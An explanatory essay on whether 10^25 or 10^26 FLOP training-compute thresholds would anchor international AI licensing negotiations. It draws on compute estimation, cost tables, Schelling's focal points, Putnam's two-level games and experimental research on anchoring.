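# 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as anchors in international negotiations over an AI training threshold

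## What the two figures measure and what a treaty would use them for

Governments that regulate the most powerful AI models need a rule for deciding which models count. Several have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Extra duties apply to any model whose training compute exceeds a threshold set in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", while US Executive Order 14110 (since revoked), California's SB 53 and several later laws use 10^26. No government is known to have proposed either number in treaty talks.

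States may still hold such talks. Several draft treaties propose licensing, which would require approval for any training run above an agreed threshold. States setting that threshold might start from 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Which they choose, and whether the choice matters, depends partly on how much difference a factor of ten makes in practice and partly on what happens to a developer who exceeds the threshold.

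### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Both thresholds are total numbers of operations, which are easy to confuse with the speeds that chip makers advertise in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled rather than its speed.

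One way to find the total FLOP used in training is to multiply the chips' speed by the time they run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A developer would need about 53,000 of these chips to reach 10^25 in a week, and 530,000 to reach 10^26. The real numbers would be higher, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other.

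The other way needs only two facts about the model. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. Two operations plus four makes six, so:

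training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

(Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. For those, only the active parameters go into the formula.)

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying its 405 billion parameters by the number of tokens and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU figure and well under half of the American one. Meta would have needed a licence for this model under a treaty with a threshold of 10^25, but not under one with a threshold of 10^26.

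The formula matters to a licensing treaty because a developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data in advance, so both sides can work out before training starts whether a run will need approval.

The formula doesn't specify which computing counts as "training". Developers first train a model on a huge dataset (pre-training) and then refine it with smaller, more targeted rounds (fine-tuning and other post-training). The AI Act counts all of this, plus the compute used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the known statistical relationships between compute and performance describe pre-training, and that re-measuring a model each time somebody fine-tunes it would be impractical. They also point out that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one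 small robotics model. Those numbers date from 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into post-training, so the gap between the two totals has probably grown.

Two states could sign a treaty with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and measure compute differently. Heim and Koessler think the exact method of measurement isn't critical, since the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Their argument seems right for a duty to notify but is less convincing for a licence, where a developer just under the threshold has a strong reason to argue about definitions.

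### What a factor of ten costs

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $104 million and one of 10^25 FLOP about $10.4 million. He assumed that the developer rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, a price that presumes a bulk discount, and gets 40% of the roughly 2,000 trillion FLOP/s that each chip can reach in an 8-bit number format. On those assumptions, 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. Clark then multiplied the cost by 1.5 to cover bugs, hardware faults and false starts.

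H100 rental prices have fallen since then, but Clark's $2 was low even for 2024, and recent prices are still above it. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a page by the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the H100 at $2.82 an hour, down from $5.78 in early 2024. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a similar price for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. The table below changes the price and keeps Clark's other assumptions (8-bit arithmetic, 40% efficiency, 50% extra for mishaps). The last row also replaces the H100 with the B200, a newer Nvidia chip rated at about 4,500 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic.

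| Chip and hourly price | Chip-hours for 10^26 | Cost of 10^25 | Cost of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.00 (Clark, March 2024) | 34.7 million | $10.4 million | $104 million |
| H100 at $2.82 (SemiAnalysis) | 34.7 million | $14.7 million | $147 million |
| H100 at $3.53 (EconoTimes, advertised, October 2026) | 34.7 million | $18.4 million | $184 million |
| B200 at $3.68 (SemiAnalysis, April 2026) | 15.4 million | $8.5 million | $85 million |

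The later H100 rows are higher than Clark's estimate because Clark assumed such a low hourly rate. SemiAnalysis records contract prices of $2.50 to $3.10 an hour for early 2024. On a B200 the run costs less than Clark's estimate, because the newer chip does more than twice the work in an hour. Prices may also have dropped lately. At the end of November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. The number format affects the cost more than the rental price or the choice of chip does. A developer who trains in the more cautious 16-bit format gets about half the speed from the same chip, and so pays about twice as much. Still, the orders of magnitude don't change. A run at 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $10 million to $20 million, and a run at 10^26 roughly $100 million to $200 million.

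These sums cover only the final training run. They leave out salaries and earlier experiments, which can make up most of the cost. For example, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, OpenAI used about a fifth of 10^26 operations to train GPT-4, which would cost around $21 million at Clark's rates. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that developing GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million. OpenAI's use of older chips explains some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

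So the lower figure covers firms that can spend perhaps $10 million on a single run, and the higher one covers only those willing to spend ten times as much. Clark thought in 2024 that very few companies had spent $100 million on one run, but that many had spent more than $10 million. Clark guessed that these included the French company Mistral, and predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it had expected.

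### Why regulators count compute at all

Regulators would like to measure how dangerous a model is, but they can't do that until the model exists, and even then they can't do it very well. Compute is a stand-in for that measurement, and Heim and Koessler give several reasons for thinking it is the best one available.

The most important reason to base a threshold on compute is that compute tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, through misuse or because people come to rely on them. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts. And because compute is so expensive, a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies.

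Training compute has two further advantages that count for more in a treaty than in a domestic law. First, a low figure is hard to fake. A developer could train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous skills, but one who uses less compute with the same methods gets a worse model. Second, outsiders can check the figure. Companies that rent out chips already record chip-hours for billing, and Heim and Koessler note that they could confirm a total without seeing the model's design or training data, and suggest that this could support verifiable commitments between states. A treaty that relied on capability tests would require giving foreign inspectors much closer access to the model itself.

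Compute is a weak measure of danger because it is only loosely related to a model's errors, as errors are to capability and capability is to risk. Heim and Koessler call it "a very crude proxy for risk". Some small models are dangerous, and no threshold anywhere near 10^25 FLOP would cover them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that found tens of thousands of candidate poisons in under six hours when researchers set it to look for them. The compute needed for a given capability also falls as methods improve.

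In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the better post-training techniques improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The tenfold gap between 10^25 and 10^26 falls within that range, so a model at the lower figure with good post-training might match a model at the higher figure without it. Heim and Koessler don't think this defeats the purpose of a threshold, because developers apply the same techniques to bigger models too, so the ranking of models stays mostly the same. But it makes it hard to argue that danger begins at one of these figures and not the other.

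They conclude that a compute threshold should work as a first filter. It should pick out the few models worth examining more closely, and the developer's obligations should depend on what that examination finds. Other fields use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full risk assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from platforms with 45 million or more monthly users. The AI Act fits this pattern reasonably well, since a developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can still try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

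### Reporting, licensing and prohibition

A threshold can trigger at least three kinds of duty. A reporting rule, like the one in Executive Order 14110, requires the developer to tell the government about the model and share its test results, but not to get permission. The AI Act requires more, including risk assessment and mitigation, but it doesn't require approval before training either.

Under a licensing rule, the developer must wait for approval. US politicians have proposed such a rule but have not passed one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a 2024 bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Under the bill, developers of smaller models would register them and run standard tests, while developers of larger models would submit a safety plan and obtain a permit.

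A prohibition bans all training above a set amount of compute, or allows it only with narrow exceptions. One proposal would exempt a multinational consortium working on AI safety, and another would exempt models with strong evidence of safety.

A threshold that suits one of these duties may be wrong for another, because the consequences of a mistake differ. Suppose a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers twenty harmless models. A reporting duty would produce twenty sets of paperwork, a licensing duty would delay twenty projects while officials reviewed them, and a ban would prevent all twenty models from being built. Heim and Koessler conclude that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. On that principle, a state that accepts 10^25 for the AI Act's duties could reasonably want 10^26 or more for a licence.

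However, the same threshold also lets some models through, which is a reason to set it lower. One dangerous run that needed no licence would do more damage to a treaty meant to stop a catastrophe than one missing form would do to a reporting law. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions a safety buffer, with oversight starting below the level that causes concern, to allow for what post-training can add later. The width of the buffer is a judgment about risk, and states will differ on it.

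Licensing before training also relies more heavily on the compute figure than using it as a filter does, because the regulator must decide whether to approve a run before there is a finished model to test. It can look at the developer's plans, security and earlier models, but the closer review that Heim and Koessler rely on to correct for the crudeness of compute comes mostly after training. A ban relies on the figure even more, because it removes that review altogether, apart from any exceptions it allows.

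None of this was at stake when legislators wrote the existing figures. According to Heim and Koessler, the most advanced models in mid-2024 were trained with roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The EU's threshold covered the leading models of the day, while the American one was set to cover the next generation. Both were meant to identify which developers to watch. A negotiator who proposed 10^25 because the EU already uses it, or 10^26 because California does, would be proposing a number chosen for a lighter duty, and would still have to justify to the other side using it in a licensing regime.

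The treaty might not have to choose between the two figures. It could set tiers, for example by requiring reporting from 10^25 FLOP and licensing from 10^26, and perhaps add a ceiling above both. Each side's number would then appear in the text, and the harder bargaining would be over which duty to attach to each.

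## Bargaining theory: when a known number settles a negotiation

Compute is too crude a measure of danger for anyone to calculate the right threshold for a licensing treaty. Two delegations could each defend a wide range of numbers without either proving the other wrong, but they would still have to agree on one. The economist Thomas Schelling developed a theory of how people reach agreement in such cases, and it gives the main reason to think that a number already written into law would have an advantage.

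### Why a conspicuous number can end the argument

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) examines bargaining in which a better deal for one side is worse for the other. For example, a buyer might be willing to pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller might accept as little as $16,000. Both prefer any price in between to no sale. If both know this, then whatever price they discuss, each knows that the other would give some ground rather than lose the sale. The buyer should hold out only if she expects the seller to give in, and the seller should give in only if he expects her to hold out. Schelling writes that there is "no resting place" in this circular reasoning, so it doesn't lead them to a particular price.

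People do reach deals, though, and Schelling's explanation is that some outcomes stand out. A negotiator who has been asking for 60% can plausibly stop at 50%, because half is an obvious place to stop. If she drops to 49%, the other side will assume she'll keep conceding. An obvious outcome gives both sides a reason to expect no further retreat. That reason doesn't have to be a good one, because anyone defending the outcome can ask where else they would stop.

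Outcomes can stand out because they are round numbers, equal shares, natural boundaries or precedents. Schelling noticed that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in something very simple, or even in shares taken from "some previous but logically irrelevant negotiation". One of his examples is the UN relief agency founded during the Second World War. Its members considered many formulas for their contributions and chose a flat 1% of gross national product, which was also the formula the United States preferred.

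The remark about irrelevant negotiations applies closely to AI. On Schelling's account, 10^25 FLOP could settle talks about licensing even though EU legislators chose it for a less demanding requirement, because negotiators only need to recognise the number and expect each other to recognise it.

An obvious outcome may still favour one side. Schelling thought it could give that side bargaining power it wouldn't otherwise have, so much of a negotiator's skill lies in making the right outcome look obvious before the talks begin. A committee dividing up costs, for instance, will think differently about "dues" than about "taxes", and its members will bring precedents from earlier talks they attended. Similarly, talks about models with "systemic risk", the EU's phrase, would bring 10^25 to mind, while talks about "frontier" models, the term in California's law, would suggest 10^26.

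### Anchors and focal points

Schelling's conspicuous outcomes are now known as focal points. They are easy to confuse with anchors, which are numbers that pull a person's judgement towards them. If an official with no firm view on the threshold hears 10^25 first, her estimate may be lower than if she had heard 10^26. Anchoring can affect one person without anybody else knowing about it.

Theorists came to define a focal point as an option that everyone finds conspicuous and whose conspicuousness is common knowledge, according to *Focal Points in Negotiation* (Schuessler and van der Rijt, 2019). Common knowledge means that all the parties know the option is conspicuous, know that the others know it, and so on. An official could think 10^25 is a silly threshold and still settle on it because she expects the other delegation to do the same.

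Anchoring and focal points should affect AI talks differently. If anchoring is the main influence, the first number proposed should pull the result towards it without fixing it. Talks that open at 10^25 might end at 2 or 3 × 10^25, and the pull should weaken when delegations bring their own technical estimates. If 10^25 works as a focal point, the result should be either exactly 10^25 or largely unrelated to it, and expertise should matter less. A second well-known figure should also weaken a focal point more than an anchor, because the parties can no longer be sure which number the others have in mind.

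A treaty threshold of exactly 10^25 FLOP wouldn't show which influence produced it, since an anchored delegation might round its figure to a power of ten. A threshold of 2 × 10^25, after an opening offer of 10^25, would be better evidence of anchoring.

The two effects may also work together. A forum post, *anchoring for coordination*, argues that a negotiator who lets the other side's opening number influence her may get a worse deal but is more likely to get a deal at all. The drawback is that this rewards people for opening with extreme numbers.

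### A worked example

A focal point can only help the parties choose among deals they would all accept. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters for 10^25 and 10^26.

State L is home to several leading AI developers and would accept any threshold from 2 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A lower threshold would put too many of its own companies through licensing, and a higher one would cover too few foreign models to make an agreement worth signing. State F has fewer such developers and worries more about what other countries build. It would accept any threshold from 3 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

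These ranges are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale, where each whole step means ten times as much compute. On that scale, 10^25 is at 25 and 10^26 at 26, and doubling the threshold always moves it the same distance.

| | Lowest threshold | Highest threshold | Position on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| State L accepts | 2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 | 25.3 to 26.5 |
| State F accepts | 3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 | 24.5 to 25.7 |
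| Both accept | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 25.3 to 25.7 |

The zone of agreement runs from 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25, which excludes both 10^25 and 10^26. L would reject 10^25 and F would reject 10^26, however well known those numbers are. The two states could still agree on another number, perhaps 2, 3 or 5 × 10^25. These are all fairly round, but none stands out much from the others.

Now suppose that L's floor falls to 8 × 10^24, perhaps because the treaty guarantees quick decisions on licences. The zone of agreement then runs from 8 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25. The only power of ten in that range is 10^25, which EU law already uses, so Schelling's theory suggests that the two sides would settle on it.

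Settling on the focal point of 10^25 would be a good result for F. The middle of the new zone, on the log scale, is 2 × 10^25, so F gets a threshold half as high as an even split would give. L gets a threshold just above the lowest it would have accepted. If L had lowered its floor only to 1.1 × 10^25, it would still have rejected 10^25.

Real negotiators wouldn't have this table. If L's true floor is 8 × 10^24, it has good reason to say that it can't go below 2 × 10^25, and F can't easily check.

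### Two rival figures

If F were also willing to go as high as 10^26, both figures would be available. L would prefer 10^26 and F would prefer 10^25. Each could still defend its figure by asking "If not here, where?", but the other could reasonably answer with its own figure, and they would then argue about which precedent counts.

One side may win that argument outright. Jonas Brown and William Zartman, in their chapter of Schuessler and van der Rijt's book, describe a dispute in South Africa's constitutional talks over the majority needed for an important vote. The National Party wanted 75% and the African National Congress (ANC) wanted 66%. The National Party came down to 70%, but the ANC refused, and the National Party finally accepted 66%.

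The other common way to end a negotiation is to split the difference. In the 1996 talks on a treaty banning nuclear tests, the United States wanted an inspection to require a simple majority of the treaty's executive council, or 26 votes. China wanted two thirds, or 34 votes. China then offered 31, and they settled on "at least 30", which is halfway between 26 and 34. As Brown and Zartman point out, no general principle justified that number.

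The halfway point between two compute thresholds is ambiguous. The geometric midpoint between 10^25 and 10^26 is about 3.2 × 10^25, which both sides reach by changing their figures by the same factor. The arithmetic midpoint is 5.5 × 10^25, which both sides reach by moving the same number of operations, but F has to raise its figure by a factor of 5.5 while L lowers its own by a factor of only 1.8. Each side could argue that the midpoint closer to its own figure is the fair one.

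Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have needed a licence under the geometric midpoint of 3.2 × 10^25 but not under the arithmetic midpoint of 5.5 × 10^25. In the first version of the worked example, the geometric midpoint falls inside the zone of agreement, but the arithmetic one is above F's limit, so there would be no treaty.

Brown and Zartman also warn that one split can lead to another. If L proposes 3.2 × 10^25 as a compromise, F can offer to split the difference between that and its own 10^25, which gives about 1.8 × 10^25.

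Negotiators sometimes prefer a round number to the exact midpoint. In talks over oil revenue from southern Sudan, the rebels asked for 60% for the south and the government wanted 90% for itself. The midpoint would have given the south 35%, but they agreed on equal shares. Similarly, negotiators seeking a compromise on AI might choose 3 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25 over the exact geometric or arithmetic midpoint (about 3.2 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25). They could also keep both 10^25 and 10^26 by using them as thresholds for separate tiers.

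A state that loses the argument over the number can still argue about what it means. Schelling suggests that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome should make it less obvious by looking for several definitions of every term. Brown and Zartman describe how President Tubman of Liberia agreed to a border along the right bank of the Cavally River without checking how "right bank" was defined. He then found out that geographers name river banks as seen facing downstream, and that he had given the whole river to Ivory Coast. A state could make a similar mistake by agreeing to 10^25 FLOP before settling whether post-training compute counts.

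### How a domestic law affects the talks

So far the example has treated each state as a single person, but a negotiator also has to get the treaty accepted at home. Putnam (1988) describes this as a two-level game, in which the negotiator bargains both with foreign governments and with legislators, agencies and interest groups in her own country. Putnam calls the set of treaties that would win approval at home the "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

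Putnam uses "ratification" for any process a government must go through to put an agreement into effect, not only a vote in parliament. He gives the example of Japan in 1930, where the military had a special role in approving a naval treaty.

A small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it can improve the terms for the side that has it. A negotiator who can honestly say "I could never get it accepted at home" is hard to pressure into concessions. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Schelling had made a similar point about laws. If legislation limits what a government can agree to, and legislators clearly won't change it in time, foreign negotiators can see that the government's position is firm.

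Suppose F has a domestic threshold of 10^25 and its parliament will reject any treaty with a higher one. If L's floor is 8 × 10^24, the zone of agreement shrinks to the range between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25. Because of its law, F gets almost the best deal it could. But if L's floor is really 2 × 10^25, the same law makes a treaty impossible. Putnam shows this with a diagram in which one side gains by shrinking its win-set, then shrinks it further and ends up in deadlock.

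How firmly a law binds a state depends on how hard the law is to abandon. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, builds a model on Schelling's idea that negotiators can commit to a position because backing down would hurt them. In this model, the ability to commit depends on what each side demands. The current AI figures may be fairly easy to abandon. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the EU's threshold without a new law. In the United States, the executive order that used 10^26 no longer binds anyone, and California doesn't negotiate treaties. The EU and US would also need new legislation to introduce licensing, which would let lawmakers reconsider the number.

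A state has a stronger claim that domestic constraints prevent it from accepting a treaty's threshold when that threshold is lower than its own. A state with a domestic threshold of 10^25 FLOP could join a treaty that sets 10^26 and keep its stricter rule at home, but a state with a domestic threshold of 10^26 would have to regulate more developers to join a treaty that sets 10^25.

Even if a firm domestic majority favors one threshold, a treaty that sets another could still be ratified. Suppose, adapting an example from Putnam, that 45% of legislators want 10^26 and would rather have no treaty than 10^25. Another 45% want 10^25 and would rather have no treaty than 10^26. The last 10% prefer 10^25 but would accept either. In a choice between the two figures, 10^25 wins by 55% to 45% and becomes domestic law. But a treaty that sets 10^26 would also pass with 55%, because the alternative would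 then be no treaty. A foreign negotiator who is told that 10^26 can't be ratified therefore has good reason to ask how legislators would vote on it against no treaty.

### Can anyone identify a focal point in advance?

A focal point is easy to find once the talks are over. People would credit the AI Act if a treaty set 10^25, and the American laws if it set 10^26. They could explain 3 × 10^25 as a midpoint and 5 × 10^25 as a round number. A theory that can explain all these outcomes doesn't predict much. Schelling accepted part of this criticism. He argued that one can't deduce by pure logic what two people will both find obvious, any more than one can prove that a joke is funny, so the theory needs evidence about how people behave.

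The theory is easier to test on an AI threshold than in most negotiations, because the main candidate numbers are public before any talks begin. If two states that would both accept 10^25 and both reject 10^26 settled on 4 × 10^25, that would count against the theory. A treaty at 10^27 would suggest that roundness matters more than precedent, because that number is just as round as the other two but has far less legal history.

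The amount of rounding involved also gives reason to doubt that roundness will decide the threshold. Schuessler and van der Rijt discuss the 2014 NATO summit, where members reaffirmed a goal of spending 2% of GDP on defence. Military and economic arguments could show that the goal should be somewhere near 2%, but probably not that it should be 2% rather than 1.97421%. Members settled on exactly 2% because it is a round number. Rounding made little difference there, since the two percentages are almost the same. Rounding 3 × 10^25 to the nearest power of ten changes the threshold by a factor of about three, and so changes which developers need a licence, which gives states much more reason to resist it.

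### Agreeing on a principle first

States might also agree on a principle and derive the number from it. Brown and Zartman divide negotiation into an early phase, when the parties look for a general formula, and a later phase, when they fill in the details. They think focal points are mainly useful in the later phase.

One example comes from the negotiations over the North American Free Trade Agreement. The United States, Canada and Mexico had to decide how much of a car must come from North America for the car to qualify under the agreement. After months of argument, they agreed to measure this by "net cost", then turned to the percentage. The United States asked for 65%, Canada didn't want to go above 60%, and they settled on 62.5%.

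Agreeing on a principle for setting the threshold could make both 10^25 and 10^26 irrelevant. Both figures reflect the leading models of a few years ago, and training runs have grown since. If states agreed today to license only models larger than any yet trained, the threshold would probably be well above 10^26.

Not every principle leads to a number, however. In their Cold War arms talks, the United States and the Soviet Union readily agreed on equality, but then argued about whether to apply it to the quantity of missiles, the types of missile or the number of defence sites. An agreement to license "the most dangerous models" would also leave the threshold undecided, and negotiators with no way to calculate one might well go back to a number they already knew.

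States could also agree on a range for the threshold before they agree on a number. Canidio and Karle (2022), in *The Focusing Effect in Negotiations*, model two negotiators who pay too much attention to whichever issue has the widest range of possible outcomes. In the model, the negotiators reach a more efficient final deal if they can first sign an incomplete agreement that narrows the range on one issue or shortens the list of issues. States might, for example, agree early that the threshold will be between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, then settle inspections and penalties before choosing the exact number.

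An editorial in PINPoints (2014), a magazine published by a network of negotiation researchers, describes focal points as elements that set the range of possible solutions but aren't necessarily the solution themselves. It gives the 2°C limit in climate talks as an example. On this view, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP could shape a treaty even if its final threshold was neither of them.

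## Laboratory experiments on anchors and focal points

Schelling thought only evidence about behaviour could show which numbers people settle on. Psychologists and economists have since run many experiments on this, mostly with students bargaining over small sums. They found that anchors usually pull people's judgements part of the way towards them. Focal points work very well when everyone wants the same thing and much less well when interests conflict, and conflicting interests are the harder problem for 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

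### How far a number pulls an estimate

In the best-known anchoring experiment, published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (Orr and Guthrie, 2006) describes this experiment and many later ones on legal decisions and bargaining.

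Random numbers may be the weakest anchors. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, pools 2,601 measured effects from earlier studies. On average, people who saw a high anchor gave answers about 0.8 standard deviations above those of people who saw a low one. The effect was smaller, or absent, when the anchor was random or when participants had an incentive to be accurate. Legislators didn't pick 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP at random, so a delegation has some reason to take both seriously.

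A study of mock jurors comes closer to the AI case. Jennifer Robbennolt and Christina Studebaker described a patient who had caught HIV from a blood transfusion, and asked jurors to set both compensation for the harm and punitive damages against the supplier. They told some jurors that the law capped punitive damages at $100,000, and others that the cap was $5 million or $50 million. The cap didn't apply to compensation, but average compensation rose with it, from $1.4 million to $2.1 million to $7.6 million. Jurors who heard of no cap awarded $5.4 million. So a number that legislators had supposedly written for one purpose changed people's judgement about another. The EU's 10^25 could affect a licensing threshold in the same way.

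Expertise gives only limited protection against anchoring. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale varied the list price of a house and found that estate agents' estimates of its market price moved too. HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* suggests this happened because a high list price drew the agents' attention to spacious rooms and a new roof, while a low one drew it to the small yard and old furnace. Similarly, officials who start from 10^25 FLOP might think first about the harm a model trained with that much compute could do, while officials who start from 10^26 might think about how few developers would need a licence.

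Anchors also affect judges. Andrew Wistrich and colleagues gave American trial judges a case about a car accident. Some of the judges learned that the injured person had demanded $10 million in failed settlement talks, a figure the rules of evidence required them to ignore. Those judges awarded $2.2 million on average, compared with $808,000 from the others. The medians were closer, at $1 million and $700,000, so a few very large awards account for much of the gap. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises a meta-analysis of legal decisions, which found only preliminary evidence that legal expertise makes a difference to anchoring.

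The two AI figures differ by a factor of ten, so the table below gives estimates of how much a tenfold higher anchor would raise people's answers in five of the experiments that Orr and Guthrie describe. The estimates assume that equal ratios between anchors produce equal ratios between answers. For the auditors, for example, a 20-fold higher anchor multiplied the answer by 2.6, which implies that a tenfold higher anchor would multiply it by 2.1.

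| Who answered, and what they estimated | Anchors | Average answers | Effect of a tenfold higher anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants: percentage of African countries in the UN | 10 and 65 | 25 and 45 | × 2.1 |
| Auditors: frauds per 1,000 companies | 10 and 200 | 16.5 and 43.1 | × 2.1 |
| Mock jurors: compensation | $100,000 and $50 million | $1.4 million and $7.6 million | × 1.9 |
| German judges: prison sentence | 2 and 34 months | about 19 and 30 months | × 1.4 |
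| Insurance professionals: highest acceptable settlement | $150,000 and $500,000 | $51,111 and $79,352 | × 2.3 |

If delegations reacted like these people, opening the talks at 10^26 rather than 10^25 would roughly double the final threshold, for example from 2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would exempt Llama 3.1 405B from licensing. This estimate is crude because the people in these studies answered alone and nobody argued with them. The insurance result is also uncertain, since the same researchers found no significant effect in another study of insurers.

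### First offers

Anchors work in negotiations even though they usually come from an opponent with an obvious motive for choosing them. *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments in which buyers and sellers bargained over a price. Whichever side made the first offer got the better deal, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price.

They also found that the advantage of going first disappeared when the other negotiator concentrated on facts that pointed away from the offer, such as the opponent's alternatives to a deal or her own target price. The samples were small, however. Orr and Guthrie list groups of 16 to 20 for these three experiments, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 between anchor and outcome.

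Orr and Guthrie combined 19 results from simulated negotiations and found an average correlation of 0.497 between the anchor and the outcome, which means the anchor accounted for about a quarter of the variation in outcomes. They interpret the correlation to mean that each extra dollar in the opening offer adds about fifty cents to the final price, though a correlation doesn't strictly measure that.

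The correlation fell to 0.37 among negotiators with relevant professional experience, although few of the studies included any. It also seemed to be lower when negotiators had more information, though the margins of error for the three groups compared overlap. The correlation was 0.54 when the anchor was almost the only figure a negotiator had, 0.47 when she also had a figure of her own, such as the value of her best alternative, and 0.38 when she knew something similar about her opponent.

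Delegations would know both 10^25 and 10^26 before the talks began, so the effect of competing anchors matters. Some evidence suggests that a second number weakens the effect of the first without cancelling it. Orr and Guthrie cite a study in which the opening offer and the first counteroffer together explained 57.6% of the variation in the final price. If one state opened at 10^25 and another replied with 10^26, both figures would probably affect the result, which would probably fall between them.

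In the largest recent study of first offers, the advantage of speaking first is less certain, and the number itself seems to matter more than who says it first. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Negotiators who made the first offer did better by 0.42 standard deviations, but after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimates ranged from 0.32 down to slightly below zero. The correlation between the size of the first offer and the final deal was 0.62, and still at least 0.37 after correction.

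Ambitious offers led to more failed negotiations and worse relations between the two sides. To find out why, Petrowsky and colleagues asked 1,052 Americans to act as the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant, with a limit of $25 million. The seller opened at $21 million, $26 million, $31 million or $36 million. When the opening price was higher, buyers offered more, but they were also angrier and thought the talks were more likely to fail. A state that opened at 10^24 in the hope of ending at 10^25 would take the same risk.

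First offers also had less influence when the negotiation covered several issues. In the meta-analysis, the average effect on the deal was 1.17 standard deviations with one issue and 0.71 with three or more. A licensing treaty would have to settle inspections, penalties and exemptions as well as the threshold, so the smaller effect is more relevant.

In five experiments, *Open to offers, but resisting requests* found that going first helped when the proposal was worded to stress what the other side would get, but that this advantage disappeared or even reversed when the wording stressed what the other side would give up. "We will license our own developers above 10^25 if you do the same" might therefore work better than "You must license yours".

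According to *When your anchor sinks your boat*, if one negotiator has all the relevant information and the other has none, each does better by letting the other make the first offer. In AI talks, a state with leading developers may know far more about planned training runs than a state without them. The less informed state could open with a more lenient threshold than those developers would have accepted.

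Psychologists have also compared round opening prices with precise ones. Precise prices are often stronger anchors, apparently because people assume that someone has calculated them, although greater precision doesn't always help and experts may react differently from amateurs. On that evidence, 10^25 and 10^26 aren't ideal anchors, because powers of ten don't look calculated, and their roundness should help them only as focal points.

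### When the players want different things

Schelling tested his theory informally with a game in which two players each chose heads or tails without communicating, and won nothing unless they matched. Matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails reversed the prizes. According to *anchoring for coordination*, 16 of the 22 people in one role and 15 of the 22 in the other chose heads. So most of the people who stood to gain more from tails still chose heads, the more obvious option. Players paired at random from these two groups would have matched about 58% of the time.

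Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested the idea more carefully, with much less encouraging results. In one game, each participant imagined being paired with a University of Chicago student and chose between the Sears Tower, a famous skyscraper, and the AT&T Building across the street. In one version, both players would get $100 if they chose the same building. In the other, the first player would get $100 and the second $110 if both chose the Sears Tower, and the amounts were reversed if both chose the AT&T Building. The *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"* also gives the instructions for a classroom game with real money, in which players chose X or Y for prizes of $5 each, or of $5 and $6.

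Players often matched by choosing the more obvious label when the prizes were equal. Even slightly unequal prizes made the labels much less effective, and players often failed to match. Unequal prizes gave each player a reason to hope that the other would give way.

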